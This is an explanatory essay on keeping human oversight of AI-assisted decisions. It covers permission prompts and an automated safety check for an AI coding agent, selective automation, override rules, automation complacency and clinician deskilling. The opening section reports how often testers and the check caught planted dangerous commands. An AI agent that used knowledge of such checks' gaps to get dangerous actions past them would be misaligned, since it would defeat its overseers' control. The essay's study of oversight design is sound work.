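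People can approve almost every command and still be paying attention. If 97% of commands are safe and useful, a careful user should approve 97% of them. To test whether people were paying attention, Anthropic had an outside firm hire 1,053 professional testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

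An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that it missed, so also requiring a person to approve every command would have raised the total to just 943, or 89.6%.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because customers get more from an agent that can work without interruption. The testers were also working on code that wasn't theirs, and might have been more careful with their own. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that the check is better than constant requests, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands.

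Many users had already given up the right to approve each step an AI agent takes. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission requests switched off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let the agent proceed without approval in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users gave it more freedom.

People behaved very differently when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. A plan is easier to judge than a single command because it describes what the agent is trying to do, and users see far fewer plans than commands. Users may also reject a plan just because they want something different, so the figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger. But it suggests that they exercise real authority over plans, and much less over individual commands.

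Anthropic has since made the automated check the default for most users. It blocks risky actions, and if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user. Organisations can also list actions that the check must never allow. People therefore set the limits and handle exceptions, while software reviews the ordinary steps. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

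### Who controls the division

The main objection to selective automation is that people decide only the cases the AI leaves them. Their share may shrink with every new model, as it did between GPT-4o and Sol, without anyone deciding that it should. They also never see the cases where the AI is confident and wrong, which make up 24 of the 800 automated cases in the thousand-case example. They may lose the skills they used to practise on ordinary cases.

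People can control a system without deciding each case if they keep the rights that determine how it works. They can set a different threshold for each kind of error, for example by letting the AI grant a loan when it is 90% sure the customer will repay, but refuse one only when it is 99% sure the customer won't. They can change what the AI predicts. They can also reserve some cases for people however confident the AI is, as a legislature might do with every decision to jail someone. Reserving cases can reduce accuracy, but the institution can calculate by how much. If the AI is right in 97% of ordinary cases and people are right in 93%, reserving 100 of those cases for people would mean 4 fewer correct decisions on average.

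The institution can also let people reopen any automated case. Suppose they reopen 40 of the 800, and a reviewer decides each one again. If they choose cases at random and reviewers are 93% accurate, the institution loses 40 × 0.04 = 1.6 right answers, and its total falls from 926 to about 924. At 15 minutes each, the reviews take 10 hours. Even if people reopened all 800 cases, the total would fall only to 894, the same as if reviewers had decided every case from the start.

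People are unlikely to choose which cases to reopen at random, since those who receive a wrong decision can often tell that it is wrong. Suppose 12 of the 40 reopened cases are AI errors, and reviewers correct half of them. If they also wrongly reverse 7% of the 28 correct decisions, they fix 6 errors and create 2, and the total rises to 930. In this example, the right to reopen improves accuracy as well as giving people a way to object.

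People usually contest only decisions that hurt them. A customer who wrongly gets a loan won't complain, so staff must also be able to reopen cases, and somebody must check a sample of the cases that nobody has questioned.

These rights may also move to different people. If a bank's managers set the threshold and its customers can reopen refusals, the bank has kept control of its lending, but its loan officers have lost much of theirs. Whether that matters depends on why the loan officers were given these decisions. If they had useful information that the AI lacks, the bank should send them the cases where that information is likely to matter, which may not be the ones where the AI is least confident. If they mostly approved what the AI recommended, they have lost a formal right that gave them little real authority.

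## Designing how a person sees, adjusts and overrides advice

Once a bank has decided which loan applications go to its loan officers, it still has to choose when an officer sees the AI's recommendation, what appears beside it, how far the officer can change it and what they must do to reject it. Each choice affects accuracy and can shift real authority between the officer and the AI.

### Judging a case before seeing the advice

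Someone who sees the AI's answer first may look only for evidence that fits it. One remedy, which researchers call cognitive forcing, is to make people think about the case before they see the advice.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues showed 199 online participants pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. Participants saw its suggestion and an explanation straight away in some rounds, but in others they had to answer first, wait for the suggestion or ask to see it.

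| Share who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice straight away | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its advice straight away followed it 64% of the time, and those who had to think first followed it 48% of the time. But overall accuracy was almost the same, so those who thought first must have lost about as many correct answers when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. The averages imply that, on meals where the advice was correct, participants were right about 72% of the time if they saw it straight away and 67% if they had to think first.

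At those rates, thinking first raises accuracy by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 when the AI is right, so it improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, thinking first would lower overall accuracy by about 2.6 points. The 5-point loss is a rough inference from rounded figures, but there is less to gain from making people resist the AI when it is more accurate.

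Doctors did no better in a trial that Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) describe in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before listening. The others recorded their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change theirs. The researchers told all participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but its accuracy over the four successive sets of ten recordings was 90%, 60%, 50% and 0%.

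Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65% of the time, compared with 52% for those who judged first. The second group's initial answers did not get significantly worse as the AI failed, so these doctors were abandoning correct answers. Their confidence in their own judgement fell faster than their trust in the AI. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable.

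With 24 people in each group, the 13-point gap in the last block is about 1.7 standard errors, so chance could have produced it. That block was also unusual because the researchers had deliberately paired each sound with a picture of a different sound. The trial is therefore weak evidence that judging first does harm, but better evidence that it is not a dependable safeguard.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether people should see the AI's advice before or after forming their own judgement. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge defendants and found that incorrect AI support did more damage when it came first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 US doctors work through written cases with GPT-4. Doctors scored 85% overall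 when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, which was not a significant difference. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher.

Everett and colleagues also noticed that the AI was copying the doctors. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time if the AI had been given the doctor's answer, and 3% of the time if it hadn't. A doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation is counting their own opinion twice. Having the AI record its answer before it receives the doctor's prevents this.

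Judging before seeing the AI's advice took these doctors about a minute longer per case. The extra time may still be worthwhile, because the first answers give the institution a record of what people think without the AI. Suppose doctors alone are right in 80% of yes-or-no cases and their errors are unrelated to the AI's. They will agree with the AI in 74% of cases if it is 90% accurate, but in only 50% if it is 50% accurate. Someone tracking the agreement rate could therefore spot a fall in the AI's accuracy even if no individual doctor noticed it. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, reports that a recent review in *JAMA Internal Medicine* also recommends forming an assessment before consulting AI.

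Another problem with showing advice only on request is that people may stop requesting it. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) reports that emergency doctors in a prospective trial stopped opening an accurate AI's advice as their shifts went on. The doctors kept full control, but they went without the advice when they were tired and probably needed it most.

### Explanations

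Explanations should help people tell good advice from bad, but the evidence is discouraging. Bihorac describes a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 US clinicians assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Systematically biased AI predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray the AI had used did little to restore their accuracy.

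An explanation is more useful if the reader can check it. Highlighting shows which area the AI relied on, but not whether it should have. In the Pakistani trial of flawed GPT-4o advice, one case described a woman with drooping eyelids and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease. The AI's advice contained a deliberately planted misdiagnosis of ALS, supported by electrical muscle test results that were not in the file given to the doctors. A doctor could have caught this by comparing the explanation with the file. Linking every claim to its place in the file would make that comparison much quicker, and a missing link would warn the doctor that the claim may be unsupported.

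Fluent explanations can also make wrong advice more convincing. In the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed, explanations were associated with better results only when people got feedback, so an institution that cannot provide feedback has less reason to expect explanations to help.

### Displayed confidence

An AI's stated confidence is useful only if it refers to the case at hand. An overall accuracy figure implies that every override needs equally strong evidence, while a calibrated probability for each case shows the person where ordinary evidence is enough to override the AI and where only very strong evidence would be. In Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, people were somewhat more accurate when they saw the exact probability than when they saw none.

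An overall accuracy figure can also go out of date. The doctors who listened to heart sounds had read that the AI was 96% accurate, and Schlicker and colleagues think this led them to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a talk by Pranav Rajpurkar, a medical AI researcher at Harvard, about a study of 227 radiologists. According to the symposium report, AI assistance did not improve the radiologists' accuracy on average. It helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI was confident, while uncertain recommendations made performance worse. Rajpurkar proposes combining selective automation with a rule that shows advice only to clinicians who are unsure.

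Hiding a recommendation that is barely better than a coin toss loses little information, but it is riskier to hide a high-confidence recommendation from a confident person, because people are often sure and wrong, as the fact-checkers were. A hospital could show every recommendation above a certain confidence level, and show weaker ones only when the doctor is unsure.

### Arguments for more than one option

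An AI can also set out the case for several answers instead of defending one. Everett and colleagues' system came close to this. After the doctor and the AI each assessed a patient, the system listed where they agreed and disagreed, and briefly critiqued each diagnosis with the evidence for and against it. The doctor could then discuss the case with the system.

Doctors who judged first scored 75% before seeing any of this and 82% afterwards. Their answers on the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 52 cases and got worse in 12. In an earlier trial with the same cases and scoring, doctors who used an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve, and Everett and colleagues credit the difference to their design. But the two trials had different participants, and no group in the new one saw the AI's diagnoses without the critiques. The AI alone scored 87%, not significantly different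 from the scores of either group of doctors.

Showing a person arguments for both sides gives them more real authority than a bare answer does, because they weigh the arguments themselves. But if the arguments are equally long and fluent, the two sides may look equally likely to be right even when one has a 95% probability. The display should show that probability beside the arguments.

### Letting people change the answer a little

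In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found that people accept an imperfect algorithm much more readily if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Participants predicted high school students' percentile ranks on a maths test, and earned more money for better forecasts. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, or rely on their own judgement.

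In the first experiment, 32% of participants chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. That rose to 76% when they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and to 73% when they could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts. The second experiment, with 816 participants, varied how much people could change the forecasts.

| Largest change allowed | Share who chose the model | Average change by those who chose it |
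|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | – |
| 2 percentiles | 68% | 1.3 |
| 5 percentiles | 71% | 2.6 |
| 10 percentiles | 71% | 5.0 |

Participants wanted some control but hardly cared how much. In a third experiment, participants tried one method and saw their results before choosing a method for ten more forecasts. Those who chose limited adjustment missed by 17.9 percentiles on average, close to the 18.2 of those who used the model alone. Those who chose unlimited adjustment missed by 20.3, and those who relied on themselves missed by 24.5. Participants chose their own methods, so the groups may have differed in skill. But Dietvorst and colleagues had randomly offered each participant either limited or unlimited adjustment, and those offered limited adjustment did better overall.

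A limit works because it caps the harm from each change. If a person can move a forecast by at most d, then

new error ≤ old error + d

Suppose the model's estimates are off by an average of 18.2 percentiles and people's own estimates by 24.5. If 47% of people accept a model they can't adjust, the overall average error is 0.47 × 18.2 + 0.53 × 24.5, or about 21.5. If they can adjust its estimates by up to 2 percentiles, 68% use it. Even if every one of them adjusts by the full 2 percentiles in the wrong direction, the overall average error is only 21.6. If their changes do no harm on average, it falls to 20.2. Raising the limit to 10 percentiles increases the worst-case average error to 27.1, while hardly any more people use the model.

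All of this assumes people are free to ignore the model. If everyone had to use it unchanged, the average error would be 18.2, so allowing limited adjustment is mainly a way to persuade people to use the model when they have a choice.

### What a limit does to private information

Participants in these experiments knew nothing about the students that the model didn't. The shop buyer in the earlier festival example did know something the AI didn't, but also overestimated ordinary demand by 40 loaves. Suppose the AI always forecasts 200 loaves and there is a festival one day in ten.

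| | Actual sales | Error with no adjustment | Error with a limit of 20 loaves | Error with free adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 200 | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Festival day | 300 | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Average over ten days | | 10 | 26 | 40 |

The limit halves the buyer's errors on ordinary days, but it also prevents most of the correction needed for the festival, since the buyer can raise the order only to 220. If festivals came every other day, the average error would be 50 loaves with no adjustment, 50 with the limit and 40 with free adjustment. Dietvorst and colleagues also caution that a tight limit may not help if people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

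### Control or the feeling of control

Letting people adjust a forecast by 2 percentiles gives them almost no say when it is typically off by about 18. For a yes-or-no decision, it may give them none. Suppose a bail tool scored risk from 0 to 100, recommended release below 50 and let judges move each score by up to 2 points. Judges could change the recommendation only for defendants with scores between 48 and 52, about 4% of defendants if scores were evenly spread.

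Participants seemed to value the feeling anyway, and were as satisfied with limited adjustment as with unlimited adjustment. Being able to adjust forecasts also made them more willing to give up control. Of those who had adjusted forecasts in the first round, 30% later chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not been allowed to adjust them. The second group never saw how badly their own forecasts would have done, which may explain part of the difference.

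Cheng and Chouldechova (2023) repeated the test of adjustable forecasts and only partly confirmed the benefit. They also let people influence how the model was built, and found that choosing the training algorithm reduced aversion to the model, while choosing the input factors did not. Few members of the public can judge which training algorithm is better, so people seem to have responded more to having a say than to using what they knew.

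A shop may reasonably let its buyers adjust a good forecast by up to 2 points to get them to try it, provided it tells them how little the adjustment can do. But it would be wrong to give a judge the same limit and call the result the judge's decision, because the judge would be blamed for errors they couldn't prevent.

### When adjustment only adds errors

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave the same forecasting task to 292 participants in Switzerland, most in their twenties. Each participant chose to receive forecasts from either an algorithm or another person, knowing both were equally accurate. One group had to submit the forecasts unchanged, while the other could adjust them without limit.

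Participants chose the algorithm 73% of the time when they could adjust its forecasts, compared with 66% when they couldn't. The option to adjust also made the submitted forecasts slightly worse, increasing the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles. Participants adjusted 63% of the forecasts, so they weren't just approving whatever they saw. But they adjusted the worst forecasts less often than the others (60% against 64%), and made smaller changes when they did.

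Dietvorst and colleagues found that letting people adjust a model's forecasts improved accuracy, while Sele and Chugunova found that it reduced accuracy. The results differed largely because of what participants would have used instead. Dietvorst's participants would have used their own poor forecasts, so getting them to use the model helped more than their adjustments hurt. Sele and Chugunova's participants would have used an equally good forecast from somebody else, so using the model more could not improve accuracy, and their adjustments reduced it.

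Sele and Chugunova conclude that people fail as an emergency brake, but that may be too harsh for this task. A forecast counted as badly wrong if it missed the student's actual rank by at least 26 percentiles. That can happen when a student with an ordinary profile has a terrible day, which nothing in the profile would reveal. A fairer test would use errors that a careful person could detect. The heart-sound trial did this, and people still did poorly.

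### Telling the AI what it doesn't know

People can also influence the advice before it appears, by giving the AI information. In *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?*, Kawaguchi (2019) tested this with a company that runs drinks vending machines around Tokyo. Every week, an algorithm chose the products for each machine, then learned from that week's sales. It raised revenue in simulations but not in the field, because the workers who stocked the machines mostly ignored it. They did so even though they had an incentive to increase sales. According to a summary by the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023), workers followed the algorithm slightly more once it used their sales forecasts.

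HKUST (2022) reports that workers told Kawaguchi they ignored the advice mainly because following it meant extra work, since they had to take out the old drinks and put in new ones. Using workers' forecasts doesn't reduce that work. Workers also avoided following the algorithm at the busiest machines, where better advice would probably have been most useful.

The increase in compliance is also hard to interpret, because an algorithm that starts from a worker's forecasts will recommend something closer to what the worker would have chosen anyway. The worker may then appear to follow it more without having changed their mind.

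How much influence such forecasts give depends on how quickly the algorithm replaces them with data. If it treats a worker's forecast as equal to k weeks of sales, the forecast's weight after n weeks is

k/(k + n)

With k = 4, the worker's forecast counts for half after four weeks and a tenth after 36. This is sensible if sales are the better evidence, but a worker who isn't told may think their forecast still has a large influence long after it has lost most of its weight.

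When a person knows something the AI doesn't, entering that fact usually makes better use of it than overruling the AI. The buyer in the bakery could enter "street festival tomorrow", and an AI that can estimate how festivals affect sales would order 300 loaves. On ordinary days, the buyer would enter nothing, so their habit of overestimating demand would never affect an order. The shop could also use the same fact in its other branches and again the following year. Facts are easier to check afterwards than hunches, which discourages people from inventing facts to get the answer they want.

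However, a form with fixed fields has no field for a fact like Meehl's hip cast. A current language model can read a note about the cast, though somebody should test whether such notes change its predictions by the right amount. Some disagreements don't involve a missing fact. A judge who thinks the legislature tolerates too much risk, for example, has nothing to enter. And someone who can only supply facts acts as a witness, since the AI still makes the decision.

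The rights to enter facts and to override the AI work best in sequence. The person first enters a fact the AI lacks, and the AI recalculates its recommendation. If the person still disagrees, they can override it, but for a reason other than that fact.

### What an override should require

Few studies compare override rules directly, so the choice between them depends mostly on arithmetic and on what staff have done in the field. For example, the reviewer introduced at the start overrides a 90% accurate AI in 10 of 100 cases and is right in 3 of them. Two of the 10 overrides rest on facts the AI lacks, and both are among the 3 that are right.

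| Rule | Overrides that stand | AI errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Free override | 10 | 3 | 7 | 86% |
| A tedious form that stops half of them at random | 5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 88% |
| Override only with a fact the AI lacks | 2 | 2 | 0 | 92% |
| An equally skilled second reader must independently agree | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 90.4% |

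Free override is quick and leaves the person with the most authority. It suits people whose overrides help more often than they hurt, and emergencies when there is no time for anything else.

Asking people to give a reason for overriding the AI helps if it changes which overrides they make. A form that is merely tedious would deter good overrides as much as bad ones, so it should ask what the person knows that the AI doesn't. This won't screen out every bad override, since a bail judge can always write "lives in another state". But the institution can later calculate the override precision for each kind of reason and tell staff which kinds have been reliable.

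Asking people for reasons only when they disagree with a recommendation also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. The vending-machine workers and the emergency doctors both avoided small amounts of extra effort, and a reviewer with a long queue may do the same. Also asking for reasons in a random sample of acceptances would reduce this difference in effort.

A second reader helps because two objections that are too weak separately can together justify an override. The reviewer's objections have a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, below the 9 she needs. If a colleague who is equally good at spotting errors independently raises the same objection, the combined ratio is about 15. The drawback is that two of her three good overrides will usually fail, because the colleague misses most AI errors too. If the colleague just trusts her, accuracy goes back to 86%, so the colleague should read the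 case without knowing that anyone has objected.

A supervisor who approves an override knows which answer the worker wants, so this approval is a weaker check than a review by someone who doesn't know. Child welfare call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's approval to decline investigations that the screening tool labelled mandatory, and they declined about a third of them. Those workers had useful information, so a stricter rule might have done harm.

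Discretion could also widen with a person's record. New staff might start with a second reader or a small adjustment limit, and gain freedom as their overrides prove right. The bail judges' differences in skill lasted over time, which is what this rule needs. But a record takes a long time to build. If errors cost the same and a person's override precision is q, the number of overrides needed to show that they are better than a coin toss is roughly

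3.84 × q(1 − q)/(q − 0.5)²

That is about 20 overrides for someone who is right 70% of the time and 92 for someone who is right 60% of the time. A person who overrides one case in ten would need more than 900 cases to reach 92 overrides, and even more where selective labels hide some outcomes.

People may also override an algorithm to protect their reputations. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner, 2024) models workers who combine an algorithm's forecast with private information, which is worse for less skilled workers. Following the algorithm can reveal that a worker has little to add, so less skilled workers override it to look capable. An institution that treats wide discretion as a mark of status could strengthen that temptation. It should grant discretion for overrides that turned out better than the AI's recommendation, and never for the number of overrides.

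Basing discretion on a person's record suits buyers and price managers better than judges. A shop can give two buyers different limits without wronging anyone, but two defendants in the same court could fairly object if only one of their judges was allowed to depart from a recommendation.

### Matching the design to the conditions

In a summary of their experiment, Sele and Chugunova say that the balance between uptake and accuracy probably depends on how reliable the AI is, how expert the person is, and whether the person can see and process the AI's inputs. The table lists the other conditions that affect the choice.

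| Condition | Design that fits | Main cost or risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use is voluntary and people know little that the AI doesn't | Small, limited adjustment | People cannot correct large errors, and may think they have more control than they do |
| People sometimes know a specific fact the AI lacks | Let them enter the fact, then recalculate, then allow an override | The AI may misjudge an unfamiliar fact |
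| People often have information that is hard to write down | Free override | Bad overrides get through with the good ones |
| The AI's reliability varies from case to case | A calibrated probability for each case | Overconfident people may still reject strong advice |
| The AI could fail without warning | Record a first judgement, and have someone monitor disagreements | About a minute per case in one trial, with no dependable gain in accuracy |
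| People can check the AI's claims against a file | Explanations that link to the evidence | Checking takes time, and fluent errors can persuade |
| Staff are tired or hurried | Show advice automatically, and make accepting and rejecting equally easy | More deference when the AI is wrong |
| A wrong override does serious harm and there is time to check | An independent second reader | Most good overrides may fail too |
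| Outcomes are visible and staff differ in skill | Discretion that widens with results | Slow to establish, and unfair where people have a right to equal treatment |

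## Keeping people willing and able to disagree

People can stop overriding an AI even when they still have the right to. Checking recommendations takes effort and rarely finds a mistake when the AI is good. People may also lose the skill to judge cases without the AI, or expect more blame for a mistake made against its advice. Making the override procedure easier solves none of these problems.

### Why a better AI gets less checking

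Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, models a recruiter who sees an AI's opinion of each job candidate. The recruiter can follow the AI or make the effort to find out for certain whether the candidate is good. Checking is worthwhile if

chance that the AI is wrong × value of a right decision > cost of checking

Suppose a right decision is worth $1 to the recruiter, and checking a candidate takes 20 cents' worth of effort. If the AI is right 75% of the time, checking gains 25 cents on average, so the recruiter checks every candidate and makes no mistakes. If the AI is right 85% of the time, checking gains only 15 cents, so the recruiter follows the AI every time, and accuracy falls from 100% to 85%. Aghion and Tirole's principal also looks into fewer cases as her agent improves, but in this example the AI's improvement makes the final decisions worse.

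This result depends on the assumption that checking always gives the right answer. If recruiters who check are right only 80% of the time, they would do better to follow the 85% accurate AI, and their lack of effort does no harm. Dell'Acqua argues that a more realistic version would keep the basic tension, but acknowledges that this model rules out an overconfident person overriding a more accurate AI. That is a serious omission for an institution whose AI is usually more accurate.

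### The experiment with recruiters

Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform. Each looked at 44 job applications and decided which applicants were good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from an OECD survey that had measured people's maths ability, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters earned their usual hourly rate plus up to $20 for accuracy.

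Dell'Acqua randomly assigned the recruiters to work with no AI or with one of three AIs, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The recruiters practised on 12 applications with feedback, then judged the other 32 without feedback. The results below come from those 32 applications and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate AI | 85% accurate AI | Near-perfect AI |
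|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct interview decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Recommendations followed | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The evidence on effort is fairly strong. Recruiters with the 75% accurate AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% accurate one, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. But recruiters with the better AI spent about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI seems to have increased effort, rather than the better one reducing it. It's unclear what recruiters with the weaker AI did with the extra time, since they didn't open significantly more of each applicant's details.

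The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The two groups' accuracy differed by only 1 percentage point, which could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The claim depends on the confidence-weighted measure, where the difference is borderline significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the statistical adjustments).

In *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) criticises the usual account of this experiment. Recruiters with high-quality AI were slightly more accurate than those with none, but Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, says they made worse decisions than those with low-quality AI or none. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the AI that recruiters read differed in more than the accuracy figure. The better AI was described as having performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the weaker one as having performed "well" and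 made "some". This wording may have affected how hard recruiters worked. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, but he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

Collins's main objection is that the better AI would have been right 85% of the time without a recruiter. Recruiters rejected about 26% of its recommendations and accuracy fell to 74.4%, which implies that they were right in only about 30% of those overrides. They even rejected 15% of the near-perfect AI's recommendations. The recruiters were paying attention, and more vigilance of the same kind would not have helped.

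An institution therefore shouldn't choose a worse AI to keep its staff alert. Agarwal and colleagues' fact-checking results are a reason not to hide the AI's exact probability for that purpose either. It may be better to make checking more rewarding through stronger incentives, which Dell'Acqua suggests but didn't test. If a right decision were worth $2 to the recruiter in the example, checking the 85% accurate AI would gain 30 cents and again be worth the effort. Selective automation could also help, because people see only the doubtful cases. If the AI is right in 60% of those, checking gains 40 cents even when a right decision is worth the original $1.

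### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Effort can return quickly if incentives change, but lost skill may take longer to rebuild. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. A common measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

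*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection was still lower after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

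The study had no comparison group of centres that didn't introduce the AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first. Busier doctors might have hurried, and the researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that other differences between the two groups of patients probably remained after adjustment.

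The results with the AI switched on are also puzzling. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of those examinations, no better than before the AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors had become worse at detection and that the AI only partly made up for it. But a shift toward lower-risk patients would also reduce detection with and without the AI, and we can't tell from the data which explanation is right. Advanced adenomas matter more for cancer, and the average number found per examination hardly changed.

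Even if the AI was responsible, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose their skill. They may instead have paid less attention because they had got used to the AI marking growths for them. If so, the problem should be easier to fix than a loss of skill.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of at least 5 millimetres.

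| | Before AI | With AI | After AI removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group was significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. For the experienced doctors, the plausible change in the odds of finding a polyp ranged from a 24% fall to a 12% rise. The estimated fall in Poland was 31%. Both studies may still be right, because the Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using the AI.

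Their study has limits too. It would miss a change in how well doctors detect smaller polyps, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Doctors may also have improved with time, which would hide a loss of skill. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem in a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline either.

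An October 2026 review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. AI can also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on quality measures when working independently, though the study covered only six doctors and looked back at existing records. In *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance*, trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot while an AI showed them the path an expert's movements would take. They did better than other trainees and kept that advantage in three sessions without the guidance. These trainees still made every stitch themselves, whereas someone who approves an AI's diagnoses may never practise diagnosing.

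### Unaided practice and rotation

The obvious precaution is to have people regularly work without the AI, or to rotate them between jobs with and without it. Neither has been properly tested, because none of these studies compared people who get regular unaided practice with similar people who don't.

The Polish centres were already alternating between AI and non-AI days. After the AI arrived, doctors still performed 47% of examinations without it. If the AI did cause the drop in detection, that much unaided practice didn't prevent it. Doctors might need longer periods without AI, as in Norway, or feedback on what they missed.

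When doctors practise on real patients, those patients also lose the AI's help. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by about 8 percentage points. At that rate, in every 100 unaided examinations, doctors would find no adenoma in about 8 patients in whom they would have found one with the AI. The number would be smaller where the AI helps less, as it did for the experienced Norwegian doctors. For tasks like reading X-rays, staff can instead practise on old cases with known answers, which takes time but puts no patient at risk.

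Unaided practice matters most for people who are still learning. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a 2026 review for people who perform ultrasound scans, recommends that training preserve the ability to scan and interpret without AI, though it notes that there is no direct evidence of lost skill in that profession. The advice is still sensible, because someone who never learned to read a scan can't tell when the AI has misread one.

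Individual doctors are unlikely to notice their own decline. An 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% requires about 820 examinations in each period, more than all 19 Polish doctors together performed in either period without AI. An institution would have to pool results across staff and over a longer time.

### Recommendations as cover

Alert and skilled people may still follow a recommendation because it protects them if something goes wrong. Albright's study of bail in Kentucky separates this motive from the information a recommendation provides. Judges already had the risk ratings when the 2011 law added its recommendation against money bail, so if recommendations mattered only for their information about risk, the judges' decisions should not have changed.

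The share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who avoided money bail rose by 15 percentage points from 31%, an increase of about half. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had ignored the ratings until the law required them to consider them. Albright estimates that judges were already using the ratings in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, the estimated effect of the recommendation itself is a 30–40% rise in the share avoiding money bail among marginal cases, those just below the cutoff for high risk.

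In Albright's model, judges set money bail when

chance of misconduct if released × blame for that release > chance that money bail leads to jail × cost to the judge of jailing someone

Suppose a judge gives a weight of 10 to the blame for a release that goes wrong and a weight of 2 to jailing someone, and half of defendants given money bail stay in jail. Setting money bail then has an expected weight of 1 (half of 2), so the judge sets it for anyone with more than a 10% chance of misconduct. If a recommendation to release halves the blame, the threshold rises to 20%. Defendants between 10% and 20% now avoid money bail, although the judge has learned nothing new about them.

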